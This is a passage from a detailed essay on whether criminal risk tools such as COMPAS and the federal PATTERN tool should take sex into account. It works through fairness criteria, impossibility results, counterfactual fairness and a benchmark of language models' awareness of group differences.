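The pattern across crimes is also evidence against leniency as the explanation for the gap. Officers usually have the most discretion over minor offenses, so leniency should produce the largest gap when researchers count every arrest. But in both the federal and the Kentucky data, the gap is larger for violence. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers often prefer to use violent arrests as an outcome because they believe these are less prone to measurement error. That belief comes from work on race, however, and may hold less well for sex. A man whose girlfriend hits him may be less likely to call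 the police than a woman whose boyfriend hits her, and officers called to a fight between partners may assume that the man started it.

Past leniency would work in the opposite direction. If police and courts have long been lenient toward women, a woman with two recorded offenses has probably committed more crimes than a man with two, and one would expect her to reoffend more often. But the studies that find a gap find that she is rearrested less often. For leniency to explain that result, leniency after the scoring would have to outweigh the leniency already built into her record.

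Counting convictions instead of arrests could make the problem worse, even though a conviction requires more proof. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, followed federal cases from arrest to sentencing and found that the gaps between men and women widen at every stage. If part of that widening is leniency toward women, they would look safer in a study that counted convictions than in one that counted arrests. Starr's cases begin with an arrest, so they can't show how often police decided not to make one.

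In victim surveys, people describe whoever attacked or robbed them, so the results don't rely on police records. Researchers can use them to test whether women's share of arrests for a crime matches their share of the offenders victims describe. But the dispute is about men and women with similar criminal records and risk scores, which victims don't know. The surveys also miss drug possession and other victimless crimes, which count towards general recidivism. A closer test would be to ask people with known risk scores, in confidence, what crimes they had committed since being scored, and compare their answers with their arrests. That comparison would still depend on men and women being equally honest.

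In Kentucky, men and women with the same score had the same chance of a new arrest. If police there are also lenient towards women, the women at each score were committing more crimes than the men, and the sex-blind PSA understates their risk. Anyone who dismisses the Broward gap as a product of lenient policing has to accept that conclusion or explain why police are lenient in Broward but not in Kentucky.

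Leniency could also explain part of the gap. If police arrested women 10% less often than men for the same conduct, the 37% rearrest rate among moderate-risk women on federal supervision would correspond to about 41% for men who behaved the same way. The men's actual rate was 52%, which leaves a gap of 11 points instead of 15.

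## What changes when a tool takes sex into account?

A developer whose tool overstates women's risk can add sex as an input, fit separate models for men and women, or keep one model and set separate cut-offs. Some tools instead rank each person against others of the same sex, which can make the overstatement worse. PATTERN, the tool that American federal prisons use, has separate models and separate cut-offs. Its categories for general reoffending correspond to nearly the same risk for both sexes, but its categories for violent reoffending still overstate women's risk.

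### Inputs, models and cut-offs

The simplest correction lowers every woman's estimated risk by the same amount. In the invented county, women's risk is on average 18.5 percentage points below that of men with the same records. If the court subtracts 18.5 points from the men's figures to estimate women's risk, its estimates will be right on average but wrong in every band. It will estimate 51.5% for women with high records, whose actual risk is 40%, and 6.5% for women with low records, whose actual risk is 15%. Because the gap between the sexes widens as records get longer, a fixed adjustment still overstates the risk of the women the court is most likely to detain.

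Separate models avoid this by giving every item its own weight for each sex. A young age or a violent offense can then add more to a man's score than to a woman's. But each model is trained on data from only one sex. Women are a small minority in most criminal records, and police arrest few of them for violence, so a model of women's violence may be based on a few hundred cases.

Separate cut-offs keep the score the same but change how officials act on it. Women in Broward with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so the county could start each level of supervision two points higher for women. For any single decision, this has the same effect as subtracting two points from every woman's score. It works as long as the tool ranks women correctly by risk, which sex-blind tools often do. But the score itself stays too high, so a judge who doesn't know about the separate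 cut-off will overestimate a woman's risk. The developers of the Ohio Youth Assessment System took a similar approach when they raised the cut-off for the girls' high-risk category.

All of these methods violate anti-classification. A legislature that objects to separate models on principle has the same reason to object to separate cut-offs.

### Ranking women against other women

COMPAS ranked women against other women by default, which can overstate their risk even further, as the invented county shows. A Wisconsin defendant later challenged the tool's use of sex in court.

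Suppose the county converts records into deciles, so that a person who outranks 30% of the comparison group gets a four.

| Prior record | Men's risk | Women's risk | Decile among everyone | Man's decile among men | Woman's decile among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| High | 70% | 40% | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A woman with a medium record scores four when she is ranked against all defendants, because she outranks the 34% who have low records. If she is ranked only against other women, she outranks half of them and scores six. This moves her from low to medium risk under Northpointe's labels, although her risk is still 25%, the same as that of a man who scores one.

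When the tool compares people only with others of the same sex, the score of a woman with a high record rises from eight to nine. Her risk is 40%, which is lower than the 50% risk of a man who scores four. A court that detained everyone scoring eight or above would jail her with either comparison group, but with the same-sex group she looks riskier than a man with the same record, when she is much less risky.

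This happens because women in the example have shorter records, so a long record is more unusual among them, and the method ranks them as higher risk for that rarity. If women tended to have longer records than men, the method would lower their deciles instead, but still for the wrong reason. Northpointe or a county could correct the problem by printing the observed rearrest rate for women beside each woman's decile, so that the nine in the example would appear with a figure of 40%.

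### How PATTERN scores men and women

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Justice Department responded with the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). Hamilton and Kigerl developed it with Grant Duwe from the records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. In *Tailoring to a mandate*, Hamilton and Kigerl call PATTERN a "gender-specific instrument".

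The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how the developers used a statistical procedure to choose inputs and weights separately for men and women, once to predict any reoffending and once to predict violence. This produced four scales, whose weights they then turned into whole points that staff could add up. Each prisoner gets a score on the two scales for their sex, and the higher of the two resulting categories counts.

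The current points and cut-offs, in use since 2022, appear in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). These are some of them:

| Item | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 years old | 35 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 13 or more criminal history points | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
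| Current offense is violent | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Infraction in the last three months | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 or more programs completed | −12 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Low category starts at | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium category starts at | 40 | 39 | 25 | 12 |
| High category starts at | 55 | 53 | 32 | 18 |

The cut-offs on the general scales are almost the same for men and women, so most of the difference comes from the points assigned to each factor. Suppose a man and a woman are both 32, with eight criminal history points (the federal courts' measure of a person's past sentences), no violence on record, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem, one completed program and no infractions. The man scores 40, which puts him in the medium category by one point, and the woman scores 34, which is low. The man could reach the low category by completing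 a second program. Both are low on the violence scale.

Separate weights don't always favor women. A 62-year-old man with 11 criminal history points, no violence on record, no diploma, an untreated drug problem and one minor infraction last month scores 36, which is low risk. A woman with the same characteristics scores 39, which is medium risk, because the recent infraction adds six points to her score but only three to his. This happens because the weights are fitted to the data for each sex separately, rather than chosen just to lower women's scores.

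Still, the women's general scale is more lenient on average. Women who left federal prison in fiscal 2019 averaged 20.3 points on it at their last assessment, and men averaged 36.6 on theirs. Applying the men's points to the women's published characteristics gives an average of 25.9. So about 11 points of the gap come from differences such as women's shorter records, and between five and six come from the different scales. A single scale for everyone would probably resemble the men's, since men were 87% of the people released.

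Having four scales also gives officials more chances to make mistakes. When outside consultants checked an earlier version, the National Institute of Justice reported three errors in the points, two of them on the women's scales, including one that doubled the points for criminal history in the violence score. Fixing these errors and a longer list of coding problems would have changed the category of 9.8% of the women and 10.9% of the men then in prison.

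### What a low category is worth

Whether a person is rated low or medium risk affects how soon they can leave prison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the rules in *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days in good standing, whether or not they complete any programs. Those who stay in the minimum or low category for two assessments in a row earn 15 days. Over 360 days, that is 180 days of credit instead of 120.

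Prisoners can use the credits to move earlier to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. People in the medium and high categories must also petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits, so the loss can be much larger than five days a month.

At their last assessment, 80.3% of the women released in fiscal 2019 were in the minimum or low category on both scales, compared with 47.5% of the men. Women are also more often eligible for the credits, because the law excludes people convicted of certain offenses, many of them violent or sexual. About 88% of the women and 57% of the men would have qualified.

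### Do PATTERN's categories mean the same risk?

The fiscal 2019 group consisted of 35,136 men and 5,157 women. Within three years, police had arrested 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women for a new offense, or they had returned to federal custody. For violent arrests, the figures were 18.9% and 5.5%. The National Institute of Justice gives the rates for each category:

| Category | Any reoffending, men | Any reoffending, women | Violent arrest, men | Violent arrest, women |
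|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

For any reoffending, PATTERN's categories mean nearly the same thing for women and men. Women reoffended slightly more often than men in the low category and less often in the others. If the women in each category had reoffended at the men's rate, 31.6% of them would have reoffended, and 31.4% actually did. In Broward, a similar calculation with two COMPAS score bands gave 46%, but the actual figure was 36%. PATTERN's categories therefore account for almost all of the difference in base rates between men and women, unlike COMPAS scores.

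The largest exception is the high category, where the women's rate was almost eight percentage points lower than the men's. This gap has little effect on time credits, because the Bureau treats medium and high alike. In those two categories combined, 68% of the men and 61% of the women reoffended.

The general scales also rank people of each sex equally well, with an AUC of 78% for both. As with the sex-blind tools, equal AUCs alone would not show that the categories were right.

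These figures also suggest that ranking people only against others of their own sex could have gone badly. The men's general scale put 23.6% of men in the high category, and the women's put 6.5% of women there. If the Bureau had labeled the riskiest 23.6% of each sex as high risk, about 1,200 women would have received the label instead of 333. Roughly 55 to 60% of those women would have reoffended, compared with 77.5% of the men with the same label.

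The violence scales do worse. A woman in the high category was about as likely to be arrested for violence as a man in the medium category. At the men's rates, about 370 women would have been arrested for violence, but 285 were. Only 56 women were in the high category, and police arrested 12 of them (21.4%) for violence, so that rate is imprecise. But the low category contains 2,350 women, and the gap between women and men there is also larger than chance would plausibly produce.

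So a tool can have separate models and cut-offs for women and still hold them to a stricter standard. The small number of violent arrests makes it harder to choose good weights, but the developers could have narrowed this gap without better weights by raising the women's cut-offs until the women's rate in each category was closer to the men's.

Few women lose time credits as a result. The violence scale alone put 47 women in the medium or high group, less than 1% of the total, while the general scale alone put 625 there. The error would matter more if someone used the violence category for another purpose, such as deciding how closely to supervise a woman after release.

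Even where the categories match well, the error rates for men and women differ widely. Among people who did not reoffend, the general scales put 29% of the men and 11% of the women in the medium or high category. Among people who did reoffend, they put 30% of the men and 64% of the women in the minimum or low category.

The 2024 review's main concern was that the scores predict differently by race, not sex, and it was still the latest review when GAO published its audit in January 2026. The Bureau of Prisons still uses PATTERN under its policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), dated May 7. BOP Reform's *At Lompoc, which days count before someone arrives?* (2026) reports that a revised federal rule took effect on September 30, 2026, but the dispute it describes is about which days of a sentence earn credits, not how staff score risk.

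### Why counting women more heavily doesn't help

A developer who wants to avoid using sex in the score might instead try adding more women to the training data or giving each woman more weight.

In *Comparing Meters to Yards*, the ten-state study of young people, Hamilton, Kigerl and three colleagues tested this idea by comparing three ways of building a youth risk tool called the MPACT. A sex-neutral version was likely to put girls in too high a category. Versions that oversampled girls or weighted the sexes equally had similar problems. Only separate models for boys and girls produced categories that represented the same level of risk for both.

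Reweighting fails because it only moves the error from women to men, as the invented county shows. Suppose the developer counts each woman four times, so that the 200 women weigh as much as the 800 men. The single score for people with high records falls from 65.7% to 58%. It now overstates women's risk by 18 points instead of 25.7, but understates men's by 12 points instead of 4.3. With a threshold of 55%, the court still detains all 280 people.

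Girls also make up a larger share of youth data than women do of federal prisoners. *Assessing the Construct Validity of the MPACT-6* (Krushas, Hamilton and Mei, 2023) tested the same tool on a slightly larger ten-state sample, in which 30.1% were girls and 48.8% of all the young people faced a new charge within 12 months. If sex-neutral scoring misclassifies girls even when they are nearly a third of the data, modestly increasing the number of women in an adult sample is unlikely to solve the problem.

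I put more weight on the youth study's explanation for why reweighting fails than on its finding that separate models produce parity. Hamilton and Kigerl also helped develop PATTERN, and Hamilton helped adapt the MPACT, so they were partly testing their own approach. The consultants who reviewed PATTERN had not built it, and their figures support separate models for general reoffending but so far not for violent reoffending.

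### Transgender people

PATTERN has a men's scale and a women's scale, so staff must choose one for a transgender prisoner. The choice can change the person's risk category. With the same record and behavior in prison, the 32-year-old in the first PATTERN example would be medium risk on the men's scale and low risk on the women's. The scoring guide in the 2024 review lists points and cut-offs for each sex but no rule for choosing between the scales.

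A tool could go by sex at birth, legal sex or the prison where the person lives. For accurate prediction, the right scale for transgender people is whichever better matches how often they reoffend, which can't be determined from any of these definitions. To find out, researchers would need records that identify transgender people and enough cases to calculate a rate. The researchers in the ten-state youth study used only male and female codes, explaining that the way agencies collect data makes anything else very difficult.

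Separate cut-offs and a single sex input have the same problem. A sex-blind tool avoids it, which benefits the small group of people affected, but it harms many more women.

### Do sex-aware scores change decisions?

The rules themselves attach consequences to a PATTERN category. If the Bureau scored the 32-year-old woman on the men's scale, she would lose the extra credits and have to petition the warden to use the rest.

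The review of people released in fiscal 2019 can't show how much time women have gained from this, because the Bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, after everyone in the review had been released. The consultants calculated the scores later from old records, which has the advantage that the scores could not have influenced who reoffended. The next review was meant to cover releases from October 2019 onwards, including the first people who might have earned extra credits because of their scores. The consultants warned that the pandemic would complicate that review because it affected both early releases and arrests.

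The benefit in practice may also be smaller than the rules suggest. GAO found that the Bureau completed only about 75% of initial risk assessments within its 28-day limit. Delays can postpone the point at which someone has two low assessments in a row and starts earning 15 days. The Bureau generally applied all of people's credits towards supervised release, but it did not generally do so for home confinement and halfway houses. A woman in the right risk category can therefore still move out of prison later than her credits allow.

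Bail and sentencing are harder to study because judges can depart from the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotally that some judges already discount women's scores. If these judges discount by about the right amount, the sex-blind score does less harm than its errors suggest, and a sex-aware score would change few of their decisions. It would mainly help women whose judges use the score without adjusting it.

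A judge who is used to lowering women's risk scores would count sex twice if she kept doing so after the tool changed. Suppose she takes 20 points off every woman's score and detains anyone whose adjusted score is 55% or higher. Under the old tool, which ignores sex, she releases a woman with a score of 65.7% and an actual risk of 40%, which is correct by her own standard. Under a sex-aware tool, she also releases a woman whose actual risk is 65%, above her threshold, because she reads the score as 45%. A court that adopts a sex-aware tool should tell its judges that the score already accounts for sex. It should also record their decisions before and after the change, for men and women with the same estimated risk, so that researchers can see whether judges have stopped adjusting for sex themselves.

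## Which fairness criteria does a sex-aware score meet, and which does it break?

When men and women with similar records differ in risk, a sex-aware score can be calibrated for both sexes. But it breaks anti-classification, and decisions based on it usually give men and women different error rates. A sex-blind score meets anti-classification. In both the invented county and Broward, it also comes close to equal false positive rates, but the same score corresponds to different risks for men and women.

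### What each criterion holds fixed

Let A be a person's sex, x everything else the court knows about them, and s their risk score. Y is 1 if the person would reoffend after release and 0 if not. The decision d is 1 if the court detains the person and 0 if it releases them. A vertical bar means "among people with". In this notation, which is close to that of Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, the main criteria are:

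- Anti-classification: d(x, man) = d(x, woman) for every x
- Calibration across groups: P(Y = 1 | s, A) = P(Y = 1 | s)
- Equal false positive rates: P(d = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(d = 1 | Y = 0)
- Equal false negative rates: P(d = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(d = 0 | Y = 1)
- Demographic parity: P(d = 1 | A) = P(d = 1)
- Conditional statistical parity: P(d = 1 | L, A) = P(d = 1 | L)

Demographic parity means that the court detains the same share of men as of women. Conditional statistical parity means that it does so among people who are alike on L, a list of factors that policymakers consider legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions.

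Most of these criteria compare men and women who are alike in some respect, while demographic parity compares all men with all women. Calibration compares outcomes for men and women with the same score, and error-rate parity compares decisions for those with the same outcome. Conditional statistical parity compares men and women with the same permitted factors, and anti-classification compares those whose inputs are identical except for sex.

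A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. If the score is calibrated, the judge can use it to estimate the defendant's risk. An error rate is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who didn't, and nobody can tell which group a defendant belongs to when the judge makes the decision.

Conditional statistical parity depends heavily on the choice of L. It is the same as demographic parity when L is empty, and it rules out almost nothing when L includes every input, including sex.

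### The invented county again

The court in the example detains everyone whose estimated risk is at least 55%. The table shows how its decisions turn out with each score.

| | Blind score, men | Blind score, women | Aware score, men | Aware score, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share detained | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Share detained, high records only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 15.6% | 17.5% | 0% |
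| False negative rate | 56.7% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Share of detained people who would reoffend | 70% | 40% | 70% | none detained |

With the blind score, the court detains 72 of the 412 men who would not reoffend and 24 of the 154 women who would not, so the false positive rates are only two points apart. The blind score also satisfies anti-classification, and it satisfies conditional statistical parity if L is the prior record. An auditor who checked only these criteria would miss that 70% of the detained men would reoffend but only 40% of the detained women would, although they all have the same score.

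The aware score restores calibration. The only score that both sexes can receive is 25%, which goes to men with low records and women with medium records, and a quarter of each group reoffends. The aware score does worse than the blind one on every other criterion in the table. The women's false positive rate falls to zero while the men's stays at 17.5%, and the gap in false negative rates grows from about 9 percentage points to 43.

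The court could equalize the false positive rates while still using the aware score by again detaining the 40 women with high records, plus about four women with medium records, whose risk is 25%. By the court's own values, this would reduce the net benefit of its decisions from 3,600 to about 2,880, which is less than the blind rule achieves, and would make no man better off. The court could also equalize the rates by releasing every man.

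### Broward by sex and by race

The Broward data show the same pattern. With a cut-off of five, Elements of Data Science calculates false positive rates of 32.4% for men and 32.1% for women, and false negative rates of 37.1% and 39.2%. Yet prosecutors charged 64% of the men labelled high-risk with a new crime within two years, compared with 51% of the women labelled high-risk.

For a high-risk label to be equally accurate for both sexes, the cut-offs on the ten-point scale would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the false negative rates would be 31% for men and 74% for women.

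The dispute over race shows the reverse pattern. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their coauthors found that white and Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended at almost the same rate, 60% and 61%. But the error rates differed widely by race. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts behind ProPublica's complaint. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labeled 805 (44.9%) high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among defendants who were rearrested, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk.

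Judged solely by these error rates, COMPAS is therefore unfair to Black defendants but fair to women. Judging it by calibration instead reverses both conclusions.

### The impossibility results

These patterns are not unique to COMPAS. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derives an equation that links a group's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to its base rate, p, and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.

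FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows just from counting people. In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. So a tool whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both groups cannot also have equal error rates for them, unless the base rates are equal or it produces no false positives.

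The equation also shows why COMPAS has similar error rates for men and women. The women's odds of a new charge, p / (1 − p), were 0.56 and the men's were 0.90, which by itself would give women a much lower false positive rate. But COMPAS made 0.95 false flags for every correct flag among women, compared with 0.57 among men, and the two differences almost cancel. The error rates are similar because the tool overstates women's risk, so the similarity isn't evidence that it treats women well.

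Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that needs no cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, a score of 40% goes with a 40% rate of reoffending, and likewise for every other score.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

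All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A few lines of algebra show why. Let h be the average score of people who reoffend and k the average score of people who don't. If scores match outcomes, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p × h + (1 − p) × k, which means p × (1 − h) = (1 − p) × k

If h and k are the same for both groups, this equation fixes a single value of p, so the base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (h is 1 and k is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions hold approximately, either the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect.

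The theorem covers sex-aware scores, since the inputs can include sex. Among people in the invented county who would not reoffend, the blind score averages 39% for men and 36% for women. The aware score averages 43% for men and 22% for women.

The results still allow some combinations of criteria. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated for each group and rank people equally well in each, as PATTERN's general scales nearly do for men and women. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a procedure that produces calibrated scores and high-risk and low-risk labels with equal error rates across groups, and applies it to Black and white defendants in Broward. But if the base rates differ, a single cut-off on the score generally can't produce those labels, so some people with the same estimated risk must receive different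 labels.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that the impossibility results mostly reveal conflicts between bad criteria. They would start from the consequences of a decision. Suppose detaining a person costs society c, whether or not that person would have reoffended, and preventing a crime is worth b. If a person's risk is r, detaining them has an expected benefit of r × b and a cost of c. The court should detain them when

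r × b ≥ c, or equivalently r ≥ c / b

The cut-off is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. The invented court puts these at 55 and 100, so its cut-off is 55%. Sex is not in this formula and matters only because it improves the estimate of r.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that one threshold for everyone maximizes this measure of benefit, and that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a separate threshold for each group. They also estimated how three kinds of racial parity would affect violent crime in Broward County. They built a model of violent reoffending from the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants and assumed that the county would detain 30% of them. Compared with the best single threshold, violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7% under equal false positive rates, 9% under demographic parity,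 and 4% under conditional statistical parity with prior convictions as the permitted factor.

The single threshold also produced a disparity, detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps mainly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. Whether a threshold is fair depends on how the court treats people close to it, but error rates are averages that also include people far from it, so they can change even when nobody's treatment does. Suppose police in the invented county start arresting women for petty shoplifting, which adds 100 women with a 5% risk, and the court releases them all. With the blind score, the women's false positive rate falls from 15.6% to 9.6%, although the court still jails the same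 40 women.

Calibration alone is not enough either, since a bank that scores applicants only by neighborhood can produce calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people. The argument for a single threshold thus depends on using the best available estimate of each person's risk, which is usually calibrated as well.

It need not follow exactly when a tool reports rough categories, because two groups in the same category can have different average risks if one has more people near the top of it. But Corbett-Davies and Goel note that this effect can't exceed one step on the scale, and the gap between men and women on COMPAS is about two steps.

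### What defenders of error-rate parity can say

Chouldechova explains why error rates can matter even when scores are calibrated. If a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between men and women who would not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If detention in the invented county lasts 60 days, then under the aware score, men who would not reoffend spend an average of 10.5 days in jail, and women who would not reoffend spend none. Kleinberg and colleagues raise the same concern, writing that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

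Long replies with an example about grading. One class section has 20 students who deserve an A and 10 who deserve a B, and another has 10 who deserve an A and 20 who deserve a B. The teacher is equally reliable in both, and 20% of the Bs in each are mistakes. That makes two wrong Bs in the first section and four in the second, so 10% of the students who deserve an A in the first section get a B, compared with 40% in the second. Long denies that the teacher is unfair to the second section. A student there can complain about a wrong grade, but the teacher read that section's papers just as carefully.

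This reply works well in the race dispute, where the tool doesn't use race. It works less well for a sex-aware score, because a man with a high score would have received a lower one if the court had entered him as a woman. But that complaint is about using sex in the score, and it would apply even if the error rates were equal.

A more promising way to defend error-rate parity is to dispute the assumptions behind the single threshold. The formula assumes that detention does the same harm whoever is detained and that preventing any crime brings the same benefit. Long, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, accepts that differences in harm can justify different thresholds. Long suggests that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which would justify a higher threshold for them and might narrow the racial gap in false positive rates.

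For sex, the same reasoning probably puts women's false positive rate further below men's, because it gives women a higher average threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that jailing a single parent may do more harm than jailing someone without children, so women's average threshold should be higher if more of them are single parents. It should also be higher if women's offenses are less often violent, as the federal arrest data suggest, because preventing one then does less good on average.

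The formula also needs a valid measure of crime, and arrests may not be one if police are lenient towards women. If police in the invented county missed more than 27% of the reoffending women they would have arrested had those women been men, the actual risk of the 40 women with high records would exceed 55%, and the court would be wrong to release them.

However, error rates are calculated from the same arrest records as calibration. A woman who reoffends without being caught is counted as not reoffending, so anyone who distrusts the arrest data has as much reason to doubt the false positive rate as to doubt calibration. In *Just Machines*, Castro rejects both as measures of fairness, partly for this kind of reason. Both measure whether a rule treats groups evenly, and officials can apply a rule evenly when the data behind it are unjust.

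Demographic parity avoids the problem because its formula doesn't include the outcome. But to match the 30% of men it detains, the court would have to detain 60 women, including 20 with a risk of only 25%. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) points out that even a tool that never made a mistake would break demographic parity whenever base rates differed. In the invented county, a court with perfect foresight would detain 48.5% of the men and 23% of the women.

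As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose minimizing the total cost of errors while keeping false negative rates within a small distance of each other. This eases the conflict but doesn't remove it. With a limit of five percentage points, the invented court would still have to jail women whose risk was below its threshold or release men whose risk was above it.

Finally, the formula leaves out effects on other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel, writing with racial groups in mind, argue that if the costs and benefits of a decision stay mostly within the defendant's community, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each group. They note that most victims of violence know the offender. The argument doesn't apply to men and women, because they live in the same households. When a court jails a man, his partner may lose his income or be protected from his violence. A court should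 count these effects when it sets its threshold, but they are not a reason to aim for equal error rates.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a criterion based on cause and effect. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. In symbols, where D(a′) is the decision the person would have received with their sex changed to a′, and X is everything the court knows about them, including their sex:

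E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

The test for anti-classification changes only the entry for sex in a person's file. The test for counterfactual fairness also changes whatever else would have been different if the person had been born the other sex. A woman with a medium record might have had a high record if she had been born a man, since men in the county tend to have longer records. The court releases her under either score, but it might have detained her if she had been born a man. If sex affects people's records in this way, both the blind and the aware score break counterfactual fairness.

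Applying counterfactual fairness requires an assumption about how each person's record would have differed if they had belonged to the other group, and data can't settle that. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent. Silva (2024), who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and gives a counterexample in which a tool scores people by how far they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same distribution in each group, so any cut-off satisfies demographic parity. But the tool is counterfactually fair only if each person would have had the same standing in the other group. No experiment can test this, because nobody is observed as a member of both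 groups.

Comparing women only with women, as COMPAS did by default, can overstate their risk. Counterfactual fairness can have the same effect. Suppose being male added exactly two arrests to a person's record. A court that based detention on arrests could then satisfy the criterion only by setting the threshold two arrests higher for men than for women. It would be stricter with women, the less risky group.

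In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that counterfactual fairness usually requires everyone to have the same chance of detention, whatever their record. Suppose a court knows only people's sex and record, and a person with any given record might have had any other record if they had been the opposite sex. Counterfactual fairness requires each person's chance of detention to equal the average chance across all the records they might have had as the other sex. For the person with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone must have the same chance.

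The court would have to choose detainees by lottery. Detaining 280 of the county's 1,000 defendants this way would prevent about 122 offenses, compared with 184 under the blind rule. If the court also knew defendants' ages, which sex does not affect, it could consider age but would still have to ignore their records.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that, for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness has an alternative that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer. In their main example, the decision-makers are admissions officers who all want students to graduate but differ in how much they value diversity. The fairness-constrained policies produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had. Their results also cover error-rate parity. Someone who thinks fairness matters regardless of its consequences could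 accept these losses, but even then the lottery is hard to defend, because it treats a person with no record the same as a person with a long one.

A more flexible version, path-specific fairness, blocks only some of the ways sex can influence a decision. A legislature could allow sex to affect decisions through people's records but not directly, which would permit a sex-blind score, or allow both kinds of influence, which would permit a sex-aware one. The criterion can be defined to fit either choice but provides no basis for choosing between them.

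### Do language models recognize relevant differences?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also ignore relevant differences between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly said the US military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike.

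They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four depend on value judgments, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions would be more harmful. In each set, the right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. One legal question asks whether a shop with a no-hats rule might stop a job applicant from wearing a baseball cap or from wearing a hijab. The answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable accommodations for religion.

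Each model gets two scores. DiffAware measures how often the model answers correctly when there is a real difference between groups. CtxtAware measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 questions without one. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing scores a third on both.

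Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the figures may not describe current ones. The published scores also combine questions about sex, race, religion and other attributes, so they don't measure how well the models handled sex in particular.

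The researchers also tried four standard instructions meant to reduce bias, including a statement that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. These lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after such an instruction, answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to draw distinctions where there were none.

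## When does knowing the group help that group, and when does it harm it?

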